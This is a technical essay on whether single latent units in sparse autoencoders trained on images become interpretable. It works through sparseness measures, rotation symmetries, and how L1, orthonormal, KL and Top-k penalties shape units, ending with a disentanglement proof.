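# Single-unit interpretable features in sparse autoencoders trained on images

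## What a latent unit is, and what it would mean to read one

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, so its training data needs no labels. Between input and output lies a hidden layer, the latent layer, and the output depends on the input only through the activity of that layer. Engineers use autoencoders to compress images and to supply features to classifiers, and interpretability researchers use them to break down the internal activity of other networks. In both cases, one can ask what a latent unit, a single neuron in the latent layer, responds to. It may represent something a person can name, such as an edge, a face or a place in a room, or the network may spread its information over so many units that none of them means much alone. According to an old idea, units become readable only when training limits how active they may be.

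### The parts, on four pixels

An image two pixels wide and two high can be written as four numbers, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark. In the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, an image with a bright left column is (1, 0, 1, 0). The encoder maps the pixels to the latent layer. Each latent unit has one encoder weight per pixel and one further number, the bias. The unit multiplies each pixel by its weight, sums the products and adds the bias. The decoder maps the latent layer back to the pixels. It also has one weight per pixel for each unit, and these weights are in effect a small picture.

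| Unit | Encoder weights | Bias | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |

For the picture with the bright left column, the sums are 1 for A, −3 for B and −1 for C. Each sum then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activations are 1, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies each unit's small picture by that unit's activation and adds the results, which gives (1, 0, 1, 0), an exact copy of the input.

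For a picture with a bright bottom row, (0, 0, 1, 1), all three sums are negative, so all three units stay at zero and the decoder returns a blank picture. The reconstruction loss, here the sum of the squared differences between input and output, is 0 for the first picture and 2 for this one. Training makes many small changes to the weights and biases to lower the average loss over a large set of images.

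In symbols, h = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Dh + d, where x is the input, h the activations and x̂ the copy, and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖². The columns of D, one decoder weight vector for each unit, make up the dictionary. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give the same scheme in *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, with other functions in place of the rectifier. The usual choice at the time was the sigmoid, whose output is strictly between 0 and 1. A rectifier sets inactive units to exactly 0, which makes it much easier to say for which images a unit is on.

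### Dense and sparse autoencoders

A dense autoencoder trains on reconstruction error alone, so many of its units may be active for each input. If it has fewer units than pixels, it has to compress the image. The lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011) give the example of compressing 100 pixels into 50 units. This would be very hard if the pixels were random, but pixels in real images depend on one another, and the network can exploit those dependencies.

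A network with more hidden units than pixels doesn't have to compress the image and can simply copy it. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, saw this happen in a convolutional autoencoder, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. When it was trained on photographs of house numbers, each of its 16 filters learned to copy the input pixels, even though training randomly switched off half of the hidden units. A copying unit is easy to describe because its activation is the brightness at one location, but the description gives no information beyond the pixel's value. So a dense autoencoder can have units that a person can name, but those units may not be useful.

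A sparse autoencoder is an autoencoder with an added constraint on how much or how often its units are active. The constraint may be an activity penalty, which is a term in the loss that depends on the activations, or an activation rule such as Top-k, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Ng argues that the constraint makes the network find structure in the data even when it has more units than the input has pixels.

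### Sparse for each image, or sparse for each unit

"Sparse" has two meanings here, and the difference matters for single units. Population sparseness means that each image activates few units, while lifetime sparseness means that each unit is active for few images. The table below shows how three codes each represent four images with four on/off units, listed in the same order in every cell.

| | Code P | Code Q | Code R |
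|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Image 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Image 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

Code P has population sparseness, since one unit in four is active for every image, but it is always the first unit. The other three are dead units, which never activate. Code Q has lifetime sparseness, since every unit is active for one image in four, but all four units are active for the same image, image 1. Only code R has both kinds of sparseness. In all three codes, 4 of the 16 entries are active. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that for on/off units the average is the same whether it is taken over images or over units, so "25% of units are active" describes all three codes equally well.

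A measure that does separate them appears in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, which takes it from the neuroscientists Vinje and Gallant. For n responses r it is

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n).

S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one of them differs from zero. Population sparseness is S computed along a row of the table, and lifetime sparseness is S computed down a unit's column. In code P, S is 1 for every row and 0 for the first unit. In code Q, S is 0 for the row for image 1 and 1 for every unit.

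Of the two, only lifetime sparseness concerns a single unit. *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering* (2016) notes that researchers often call it selectivity, and lists a further requirement, high dispersal, which means that all units have about the same total activity. Code P violates this requirement. Codes P and Q also reconstruct the images poorly, because P gives all four images the same code and Q gives the same code to images 2, 3 and 4. The reconstruction loss therefore penalizes both extremes, but it does not rule out milder versions.

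Training methods differ in which kind of sparseness they impose. According to *Unsupervised Deep Feature Extraction for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2015), sparse coding aims at population sparseness and the sparse autoencoders of that period at lifetime sparseness. Ng's penalty, for example, pushes each unit's average activation over the training set towards a small value such as 0.05. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), Makhzani and Frey object that such a penalty does not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Their Top-k rule does, but it does not ensure that every unit is used. With k at 15 on images of handwritten digits, the rule could keep selecting the same few units from early in training while the others stopped activating, so they began with k at 100 and lowered it gradually.

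### Information that no single unit holds

An autoencoder can reconstruct images well without having any unit that a person could read. Suppose the images vary in two underlying variables, or factors, that generate the data: shape (disc or square) and position (left or right).

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc, left | 0 | 0 |
| Disc, right | 1 | 1 |
| Square, left | 0 | 1 |
| Square, right | 1 | 0 |

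Every image has its own code, so a decoder with enough layers can rebuild all four. Unit 1 encodes position. The two units together determine shape, since equal activations mean a disc and unequal activations mean a square. Neither unit alone carries any information about shape, because each is on for one of the two discs and one of the two squares. Somebody who examined the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded shape.

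A single-unit code is easy to read but can represent fewer items than a population code, which uses combinations of units. Foldiak and Endres explain that N on/off units can represent at most N items if each item needs its own unit, but up to 2^N if combinations are allowed. Ten units can therefore distinguish 1,024 images if any combination is allowed. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) points out a drawback of population, or distributed, codes. In general, no element is active for a given input and only for that input, so the system can't simply count how often the input occurs. In the simpler of two models Barlow describes, reliably counting R different inputs took about R elements, although log₂ R would have been enough to tell them apart.

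Reconstruction error does not favour either kind of code, so any preference for readable single units has to come from something else. This is clearest in an autoencoder with no rectifier, whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Bengio and colleagues note that with squared error it learns the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The loss determines the space that the units span together but not the direction of any one unit within it, so another network with the same loss may mix the directions differently.

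### Where the idea came from

The hope that limited activity would yield meaningful units predates these networks. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the nervous system recodes sensory messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. On his assumptions, this meant saving impulses by using few for common inputs and many for rare ones. He predicted that a single impulse would come to signal a feature of the input that was specific "but not necessarily simple". In his example with two input fibres, one output fibre fires when the inputs differ, much like unit 2 in the table of discs and squares. He was therefore predicting selective units, but not that anyone could name what they responded to. His *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) went further, proposing high-level neurons that each stand for a pattern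 about as complex as what a word symbolises. In 2001 he withdrew part of the argument. The human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres and the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably rises along the way. He also argued that a fully compressed code would be distributed and highly active, which suits the brain badly. Minimising the number of units and minimising their activity lead to opposite kinds of code, and only the second favours readable units.

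Olshausen and Field's 1996 sparse coding algorithm learns a dictionary that rebuilds natural images from few active elements, but finding the code for each image takes a slow search. An autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through an encoder. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder with a sparsifying function between them, and learned 200 filters from 100,000 image patches in under half an hour. They chose to make each unit sparse over time, because a penalty on activity can leave the same few units always on and the rest at zero. Many variants followed, including Ng's, but in 2012 Bengio and colleagues wrote that few papers on sparse autoencoders had used the L1 penalty, the sum of absolute activations, and that a clear comparison of the alternatives was lacking. In 2013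 Makhzani and Frey introduced a Top-k rule that needs no penalty. They judged their features mainly by how well a classifier could use them, which tests the whole layer and reveals little about any one unit.

### Pixels or activations

All of these were image-trained autoencoders, which take pixels or patches of pixels as input. Today "sparse autoencoder" usually means an activation-trained one, which takes the internal activity of another, already trained network as input. Researchers train these partly because of the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

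Results do not automatically carry over between autoencoders trained on images and those trained on a model's activations, even when both use the same training loss. An image model that has learned to classify dogs may already have a direction in its activations that corresponds to "dog", and an autoencoder trained on those activations only has to find it. Pixels contain no such direction, so an autoencoder trained on images would have to build the concept itself. A readable unit is evidence about images if the autoencoder was trained on images, but at best evidence about the model if it was trained on activations.

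### Three claims about a unit

Saying that a unit "represents faces" may mean any of three things, each needing more evidence than the last. In a famous early example, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for a unit that responded to faces.

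The weakest claim is that the unit is selective, meaning it responds to a narrow set of inputs. Le and colleagues tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, and the best one separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The best of 100,000 random linear filters reached 74%, which is a better baseline because choosing the best from a large pool raises the score even without learning. The learned unit beat that baseline by about eight percentage points, so it was selective, but it still misclassified nearly 6,800 images.

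A stronger claim is that a person can name what the unit responds to. For a single-layer encoder, Ng shows that among all inputs of a fixed overall strength, the one that activates a unit most is proportional to the unit's encoder weights. For unit A in the four-pixel example, that input is (½, −½, ½, −½), which is bright on the left and dark on the right. Finding such an input for a deeper network takes a numerical search. Le and colleagues ran one for their unit and also collected the 48 test images that activated it most, and both results suggested that it responds to faces. But such pictures show only what activates a unit most, and a good name should also let a person predict when the unit will be moderately active or silent.

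Even a highly selective unit can be interpreted in more than one way. A unit that is active for one image in a thousand might respond to wheels, sunflowers and dinner plates. One observer would call it polysemantic, responsive to several unrelated kinds of input, and another would call it monosemantic and name it "round things". Foldiak and Endres note more generally that similarity between the items a code represents depends on how somebody interprets the code with respect to the world, and is not a property of the code itself.

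The strongest claim is that the unit is a stable feature of the data or the model rather than an accident of one training run. Le and colleagues tested part of this by removing images with detectable faces from the training set. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so its response depended on the data. This test doesn't show whether a second run on the same data would produce the same unit. Ng explains that training has to start from random weights because units that start out identical would all learn the same function. Chance therefore decides which unit learns which function, so stability can only mean that a unit with the same responses appears again anywhere in the layer.

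## How L1 and orthonormal penalties act on single units

### Reconstruction leaves the units free

Since many codes reconstruct the same images equally well, a penalty can make single units interpretable only if it is smaller for some of these codes than for others. The simplest case is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear and whose units can be positive or negative. It reconstructs an input x as x̂ = DWx, where W holds the encoder weights and D the decoder weights. Multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix G and the decoder by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because DG⁻¹GWx = DWx. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason reconstruction error fixes only the space that such units span together.

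Rotation is the part of this freedom that matters for single units. Suppose unit 1 equals one factor, s₁, and unit 2 equals another, s₂. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives two new units, (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Each depends on both factors, but a decoder that undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images.

Weight decay, the common penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes only some of this freedom. With one pixel and one unit, the copy is exact whenever the two weights multiply to 1, so 10 and 0.1 work as well as 1 and 1. Weight decay makes the two weights equal. With several units, it still prevents this rescaling but allows rotation, which leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Kunin and colleagues prove that one can then compute the main directions of variation from the whole decoder matrix, although each unit may still be any mixture of them. According to *PCAE* (2026),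 using a different strength of weight decay for each unit does align linear units with these directions. However, these are the directions of greatest variance, which need not be factors.

### How far a ReLU restricts rotation

A ReLU seems to remove the freedom to rotate the units and compensate in the decoder. Suppose the sums reaching two units are (1, 0) for one input and (1, −1) for another. The ReLU turns both into (1, 0), so the decoder gives the same output for both inputs. If the sums are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0), and the ReLU changes neither, so they remain different from each other. No change to the decoder weights can make the rotated network match the original. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show that a linear change before a ReLU has an equivalent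 linear change after it only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. For a sigmoid, only reordering has an equivalent.

That result covers all possible inputs, but a dense autoencoder only has to handle images, whose pixel values are bounded. A large enough bias b therefore keeps every unit positive for every image. The ReLU then changes nothing, and the decoder can subtract the constant, giving x̂ = D(Wx + b) − Db. Any rotation of the units works equally well once the biases are large enough. So a ReLU restricts rotation only if units are off for some images, and minimizing reconstruction error does not require that. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) restates a theorem of Plumbley's that gives conditions under which nonnegative values do exclude rotation. One condition is that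 every source can come arbitrarily close to zero.

There is some evidence that the ReLU matters in trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They counted the units in one layer that matched a labelled concept, then rotated the layer by increasing amounts and counted again. The count fell in a standard ResNet-50 but not in a version without the ReLU at that point, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a ReLU there. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation. These were classifiers trained with labels, so the result shows only that a ReLU can give the unit axes a special role.

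The same study connected the early layers of one small classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different random initialization. Connecting them with a linear map that could only reorder and rescale units reduced accuracy by less than 10% at all but one layer, while an unrestricted linear map barely reduced it. Two training runs therefore differ in more than the order and scale of their units, even when the networks use ReLUs throughout.

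### Two examples of what L1 selects

The L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of absolute activations to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With two signed units, no bias and two independent factors, every rotation of the code reconstructs the data perfectly, so only the L1 cost differs between rotations. This is essentially the setting of independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals. In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues formulate ICA as finding the orthonormal weights that minimize a smoothed L1 cost.

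In the first example, each factor is present with probability p, always with size 1, and is otherwise absent. The table compares the aligned code, which has one unit per factor, to the code rotated by 45 degrees.

| Factors present | Probability | Aligned code | L1 cost | Rotated code | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only factor 1 | p(1 − p) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
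| Only factor 2 | p(1 − p) | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Both | p² | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The expected L1 penalty is 2p for the aligned code and √2(2p − p²) for the rotated one. The aligned code has the lower penalty when p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. At p = 0.1, the penalties are 0.20 for the aligned code and 0.27 for the rotated one. At p = 0.9, they are 1.80 and 1.40, and the rotated code's is lower because both factors are usually present and one rotated unit can represent the pair.

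Checking these two angles is enough because the L1 penalty curve between them bends downwards, so its lowest point is at one end. Even at p = 0.9, a rotation of 5 degrees raises the penalty from 1.80 to 1.81. Training that moves in small steps could therefore stay at the aligned code even though another code has a lower penalty. The cut-off also depends on the units having no biases. If each unit may add a constant that the decoder subtracts, a unit can be active when a factor is absent instead of when it is present. Of the same two codes, the aligned one then has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.35 or above about 0.65.

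In the second example both factors are always present, with values spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The average absolute value of each factor is ½, so the aligned code has an average L1 penalty of 1. The rotated code, in which every unit mixes both factors, has a penalty of (|s₁ − s₂| + |s₁ + s₂|)/√2, which equals √2 times the larger of |s₁| and |s₂|. That larger value averages ⅔, so the rotated code's average penalty is about 0.94, lower than the aligned code's.

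The examples differ in how often a factor is near zero. For a given variance, L1 is low when values are mostly close to zero and occasionally large. Objects that appear in few images resemble the first example. They already have this distribution, and mixing them makes the values less concentrated near zero. Quantities that vary evenly over a range, such as brightness or tilt, resemble the second example, and their sums and differences are more concentrated around zero than the quantities themselves.

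The problem remains with ReLU units, because a signed quantity needs two of them, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and their combined L1 penalty equals that of a single signed unit. With four ReLU units, the L1 penalty for the uniform factors is still 1 when the units are aligned with the factors and 0.94 when they are rotated.

A spare unit can lower the L1 penalty by representing a combination of factors. Suppose again that the factors are either present or absent, that their decoder vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and that a third unit, for the combination, has a decoder vector pointing halfway between them. An image with both factors then has a penalty of 1.41, from one unit at strength 1.41, instead of 2 from the two separate units. This reduces the average penalty per image by 0.59p², which is positive for every p even though the factors are independent.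 L1 therefore favors having a unit for "red square" beside units for "red" and "square". Three ReLU units can compute this code exactly.

### Shrinkage and the length of decoder vectors

L1 also changes how strongly a unit responds. Suppose an image contains one pattern at strength a, and one unit has a decoder vector of length 1 that matches the pattern. If the unit's activation is h, the loss is (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a pattern of strength 1 gives an activation of 0.9, and a pattern of strength 0.08 gives zero. This underestimate is called shrinkage. A ReLU unit produces exactly these activations if its encoder weights equal its decoder weights and its bias is −λ/2.

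The negative bias makes the unit sparse. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) point out that if the data have zero mean and a unit has no bias, its average input to the ReLU is always zero, which limits how rarely it can be active. Shrinkage makes activations a biased measure of a pattern's strength and hides weak responses from anyone trying to name the unit, but the same strong patterns still turn it on.

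None of this works unless something limits the length of the decoder vectors. For unit A in the earlier four-pixel example, dividing the encoder weights and bias by 100 cuts the activation for the bright left column from 1 to 0.01, and multiplying the decoder weights by 100 restores the output. The L1 penalty falls by 99%, but the unit is still active for the same images. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a ReLU, scaling a unit's input weights and bias up and its output weights down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged.

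If decoder vectors can have any length, a network can make the L1 term arbitrarily small without becoming sparser. Sparse coding avoids this by capping the length of each dictionary vector. Some autoencoders use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, so that shrinking one shrinks the other. Weight decay also helps because it heavily penalizes very long decoder vectors.

### How L1 produces dead units

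Whenever a ReLU unit is active, L1 pushes its activation down with the same force λ, however weak the activation is. Reconstruction pushes the activation up only as far as the unit reduces the remaining error. If r is the part of an image that the other units do not reconstruct and d is the unit's decoder vector, a small activation lowers the loss only when d·r exceeds λ/2. If no image meets this condition, the loss is lowest when the unit is inactive on every image.

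L1 can also help to kill a unit that would have become useful later in training. Once the sum reaching the unit is negative for every image, the slope of the ReLU is always zero, so neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty changes the unit's encoder weights. Its decoder weights stop learning too, because they multiply an activation of zero. Nothing in the loss then switches the unit on again.

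Arpit and colleagues analyse how penalties on average activity, including L1 on ReLU units, push that activity down. They assume zero-mean data with uncorrelated, equal-variance inputs, and normally distributed reconstruction errors. If the penalty's push on a unit's bias is stronger than the greatest possible pull from reconstruction, the next training step lowers the unit's average pre-activation. For L1 on a ReLU unit, the push equals λ times the share of images that activate the unit, so it weakens as the unit activates less often. The theorem explains why units become sparse, but it does not show that they must stop activating altogether.

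The L1 penalty does not require every unit to activate. Codes P, Q and R from the previous section each have four activations of 1, so they have the same L1 penalty, even though three of code P's four units are dead. Le, Karpenko and colleagues found a related problem in their version of ICA. When there were more units than input dimensions, some weight vectors could shrink to zero because the others were enough for reconstruction. Preventing this required a constraint on the vectors' length.

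### The orthonormal penalty

The orthonormal activity penalty acts on pairs of units. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, used it in their comparison of sparse and dense autoencoders. Their loss for a batch, the small set of images that the network processes in one training step, is

L = (1/m)‖X − X̂‖² + (λ/mn)‖Iₙ − ZᵀZ‖_F.

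Here m is the number of images in the batch and n is the number of latent units. X holds the images and X̂ their reconstructions. Z holds the activations, with one row per image and one column per unit. Iₙ is the n × n identity matrix. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Each entry of ZᵀZ is the product of two units' activations, summed over the images in the batch. For a unit paired with itself, this sum is its total squared activation, and the penalty is lowest when it equals 1. For two different units, the sum measures how much they are active together, and the penalty is lowest when it is 0.

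The orthonormal penalty does not by itself favour any particular unit. If Q is a rotation, replacing Z by ZQ turns Iₙ − ZᵀZ into Qᵀ(Iₙ − ZᵀZ)Q, which has the same Frobenius norm. If units can take negative values, two images could have the codes (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The product of the two units' values is −0.5 for the first image and 0.5 for the second. These cancel, so the penalty is zero although both units are active for both images.

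ReLU activations cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative. The sum of two units' products over a batch is zero only if every product is zero, which means that the two units are never active on the same image in the batch. The penalty and the ReLU together therefore give single units their special role. Large biases, which let a dense autoencoder avoid the effect of its ReLU, no longer help because they keep units active on every image, where they overlap.

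The orthonormal penalty discourages nonnegative units from being active for the same images, which is stricter than the pairwise decorrelation that Amil and colleagues describe. Two independent units that are each active for half the images have a correlation of zero, but they are still penalized because they are active together for a quarter of the images.

### More images than units, and fewer

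The penalty can also be read as a comparison between images. Expanding the square gives

‖Iₙ − ZᵀZ‖²_F = n − 2 tr(ZᵀZ) + tr(ZᵀZZᵀZ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Doing the same for ZZᵀ, whose entries compare the codes of two images, gives

‖Iₘ − ZZᵀ‖²_F = m − 2 tr(ZZᵀ) + tr(ZZᵀZZᵀ).

Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change its trace, so the last two terms are the same in both lines. Therefore

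‖Iₙ − ZᵀZ‖²_F = ‖Iₘ − ZZᵀ‖²_F + n − m.

Le, Karpenko and colleagues state the same identity for a matrix of weights. Applied to activations, it means that penalizing units for responding to the same images is equivalent, apart from a constant, to penalizing images for activating the same units.

The orthonormal penalty can reach zero if the batch has at least as many images as units. When it does, each image activates at most one unit, and each unit's squared activations sum to 1 across the batch. The table shows three codes for three images and two units.

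| | Code E | Code F | Code G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.71, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Image 2 | 0.71, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Image 3 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 |
| Penalty norm ‖I₂ − ZᵀZ‖_F | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Code E puts images 1 and 2 in one cluster and image 3 in another. Code F gives all three images different codes, but both units are active for image 3, which raises the norm to 1. Code G has no overlap because image 3 activates nothing. The penalty does not distinguish code E from code G, so the reconstruction error has to. The reconstruction error also determines which images share a unit, since the penalty contains no information about what the images show. Error is usually lower when images in the same cluster look alike.

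Clustering methods have the same structure. In *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012) study a factorisation that rebuilds nonnegative data from a nonnegative dictionary and a code that is both nonnegative and orthonormal. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a weighted form of spherical k-means, which groups data points by direction. If all activations within a cluster must also be equal, the problem becomes ordinary k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

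Without that extra condition, activation strength can still vary within a cluster. Images 1 and 2 in code E could have activations of 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares also add up to 1, and a nonlinear decoder could use the difference to produce two distinct pictures. An autoencoder with an orthonormal penalty therefore only approximates clustering, and its encoder and the finite strength of the penalty make the approximation less exact. Pompili and colleagues also note that such factorisations have many local minima, so two runs from random starts may end in different clusters, and the resulting units may not be stable across runs.

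With fewer images (m) than units (n), the norm cannot fall below √(n − m). It reaches this minimum when each image's code has length 1 and no two images share a unit, even if one image uses several units. For two images and three units, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give a norm of 1, and so do (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the first pair, the third unit is inactive for both images, which does not raise the norm. Amil and colleagues trained with 256 images per batch and 1,000 units, so the minimum was √744, or about 27.3.

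No single batch, however, shows what the penalty does over a whole data set. Each of their data sets had 10,000 images, far too many for 1,000 units to give every image a unit of its own, and any two images may land in the same batch. For the squared norm one can work out the best nonnegative code. Let z be the code of a randomly chosen image and C the average of zzᵀ over a large data set. Apart from the constant n − m, the expected squared norm is

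m · E(1 − ‖z‖²)² + m(m − 1) · tr(C²).

For a given average squared length, both terms are smallest when all codes are equally long and C is a multiple of the identity. Each image then activates exactly one unit, and all units have the same total squared activity. This holds for any batch of two or more images, so small batches also push towards clustering in the long run. Amil and colleagues used the unsquared norm in their loss, for which the result holds only approximately.

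The orthonormal penalty can also increase the activity of weak units, whereas L1 always reduces it. When a unit's total squared activity is below 1, the penalty's diagonal term pushes it up, though too much overlap with other units can outweigh this effect. Amil and colleagues report fewer dead units than with L1, but they also initialized the latent layer with weights chosen to reduce dead units, so the penalty was not the only measure against them. Like L1, the orthonormal penalty gives no gradient to a ReLU unit that is already silent for every image.

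### Units for factors or for combinations

Exclusive units are selective, but they conflict with a disentangled code. For example, four nonnegative units could encode the earlier images of a disc or a square on the left or the right as "disc", "square", "left" and "right". Each image then activates two units, and if every unit is scaled to a total squared activity of 1, the orthonormal penalty's norm is √2. With the same scaling, the norm is 0 for a code with one unit per image, such as "disc on the left".

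L1 gives the same ranking if shape and position each contribute a pattern of length 1 to the image and the two patterns are perpendicular. The L1 penalty per image is then 2 for factor units and 1.41 for combination units. Given enough units, both penalties therefore favour combination units, which a person could easily name but which each depend on two factors. With 10 shapes and 10 positions, there would be 20 factor units or 100 combination units, so the size of the latent layer also affects which code training can reach.

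### Average activity, Top-k and decoder overlap

Other methods constrain different parts of the code. The penalty on average activity in Ng's notes compares each unit's mean activation q with a target ρ through a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

ρ log(ρ/q) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − q)).

This penalty is zero when a unit's mean activation q equals the target ρ and grows without limit as q approaches 0, so unlike L1 it penalises dead units. But it depends only on the mean. With a target of 0.05, a unit that is fully on for 5% of images and off for the rest has zero penalty, and so does a unit that stays at 0.05 for every image. The selectivity measure S is about 0.95 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

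The Top-k rule instead limits how many units can be active for each image, and it doesn't shrink the activations it keeps towards zero as L1 does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, list reduced shrinkage and simpler tuning as its advantages. They also describe a variant, BatchTopK, that applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can use more units than others.

Top-k affects the direction of units through reconstruction error. In the example with two factors that are present or absent, setting k to 1 keeps only the activation with the largest absolute value. The aligned code loses a factor whenever both are present, with an expected squared error of p². The rotated code represents that pair exactly but loses half the squared length when only one factor is present, for an expected error of p(1 − p). The aligned code is better when p is below ½, close to the L1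 cut-off of 0.59. Frequent factors can therefore produce mixed units under both top-k and L1.

The four methods give different results on codes P, Q and R. In code P, one unit is active for all four images. In code Q, all four units are active for one image. In code R, a different unit is active for each image.

| Method | Code P | Code Q | Code R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, total cost | 4 | 4 | 4 |
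| KL penalty, target 0.25 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k rule, k = 1 | allowed | not allowed | allowed |
| Orthonormal penalty, norm | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |

Only the orthonormal penalty separates code R from both of the others. The other methods depend on reconstruction error to do the rest.

"Orthogonal" can also describe the decoder vectors, which is a separate property. Two units that respond to nearly identical views of a room may never be active together, yet have almost parallel decoder vectors. Factors with perpendicular decoder vectors can also often occur in the same image. Amil and colleagues found that their sparse autoencoders had nearly uncorrelated activity but overlapping decoder vectors, while their dense autoencoders had orthogonal ones.

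OrtSAE penalises overlap between decoder vectors. At each step it randomly divides the units into groups, finds each unit's highest cosine similarity with another unit in its group, and averages the squares of these values. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The penalty is meant to discourage combination units, such as one for "red square" whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the perpendicular vectors for "red" and "square". If these three units form one group, removing the combination unit reduces the penalty from 0.5 to 0.

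Korznikov and colleagues tested the method on activations of language models, using BatchTopK for sparsity. With an average of 70 active units per input, it reduced their measure of combined features by 15% and feature absorption by 65% compared with conventional sparse autoencoders. Absorption occurs when a general unit does not activate on cases that a more specific unit covers, as when a unit for words starting with E does not activate on "elephant". Reconstruction was slightly worse than with BatchTopK alone, and automated interpretability scores were about the same.

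Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues tested a similar penalty earlier, in *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* (2015). They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which are probabilistic networks with one hidden layer, on patches of natural images. When they penalised either the activity of the whole layer or each unit's average activity, many of the 200 hidden units were dead, meaning that their activation probability stayed below 0.1 for every training patch. Penalising the squared cosines between the units' weight vectors left far fewer dead units and gave similar selectivity. Selectivity fell when this penalty was too weak, and fell further when it was too strong.

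## What has been proved about units that follow one factor

The examples so far compare two or three codes at a time, but a proof has to cover every possible code. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, give such a proof using a relative of the L1 penalty. They minimise a code's energy, the sum of its squared activations averaged over the data, and require every activation to be nonnegative. Both conditions come from biology, since firing uses energy and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. They prove that, among linear codes that meet certain conditions, the ones with the least energy are disentangled, meaning that each unit depends on at most one factor, though several units may share a factor.

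### Why a mixed unit costs more

In the simplest version of the theorem, the network receives k independent factors directly, each with mean zero, variance σ² and values from −a to a. The code is z = Me + b, where e holds the factors, M the weights and b the biases. The variances of the units must add up to a fixed number C, because otherwise the optimal code would be all zeros.

The proof depends on the biases. A unit's mean squared activation is its variance plus its squared mean, and its mean equals its bias because the factors average zero. To stay nonnegative, the unit needs a bias that offsets its most negative input. Independent factors can reach their extremes at the same time, so the smallest sufficient bias for unit j is a times the sum of |Mⱼₖ| over all factors k. Squaring this sum produces an extra term for every pair of factors that the unit mixes, and the total energy is

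E‖z‖² = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no unit has weights on two factors.

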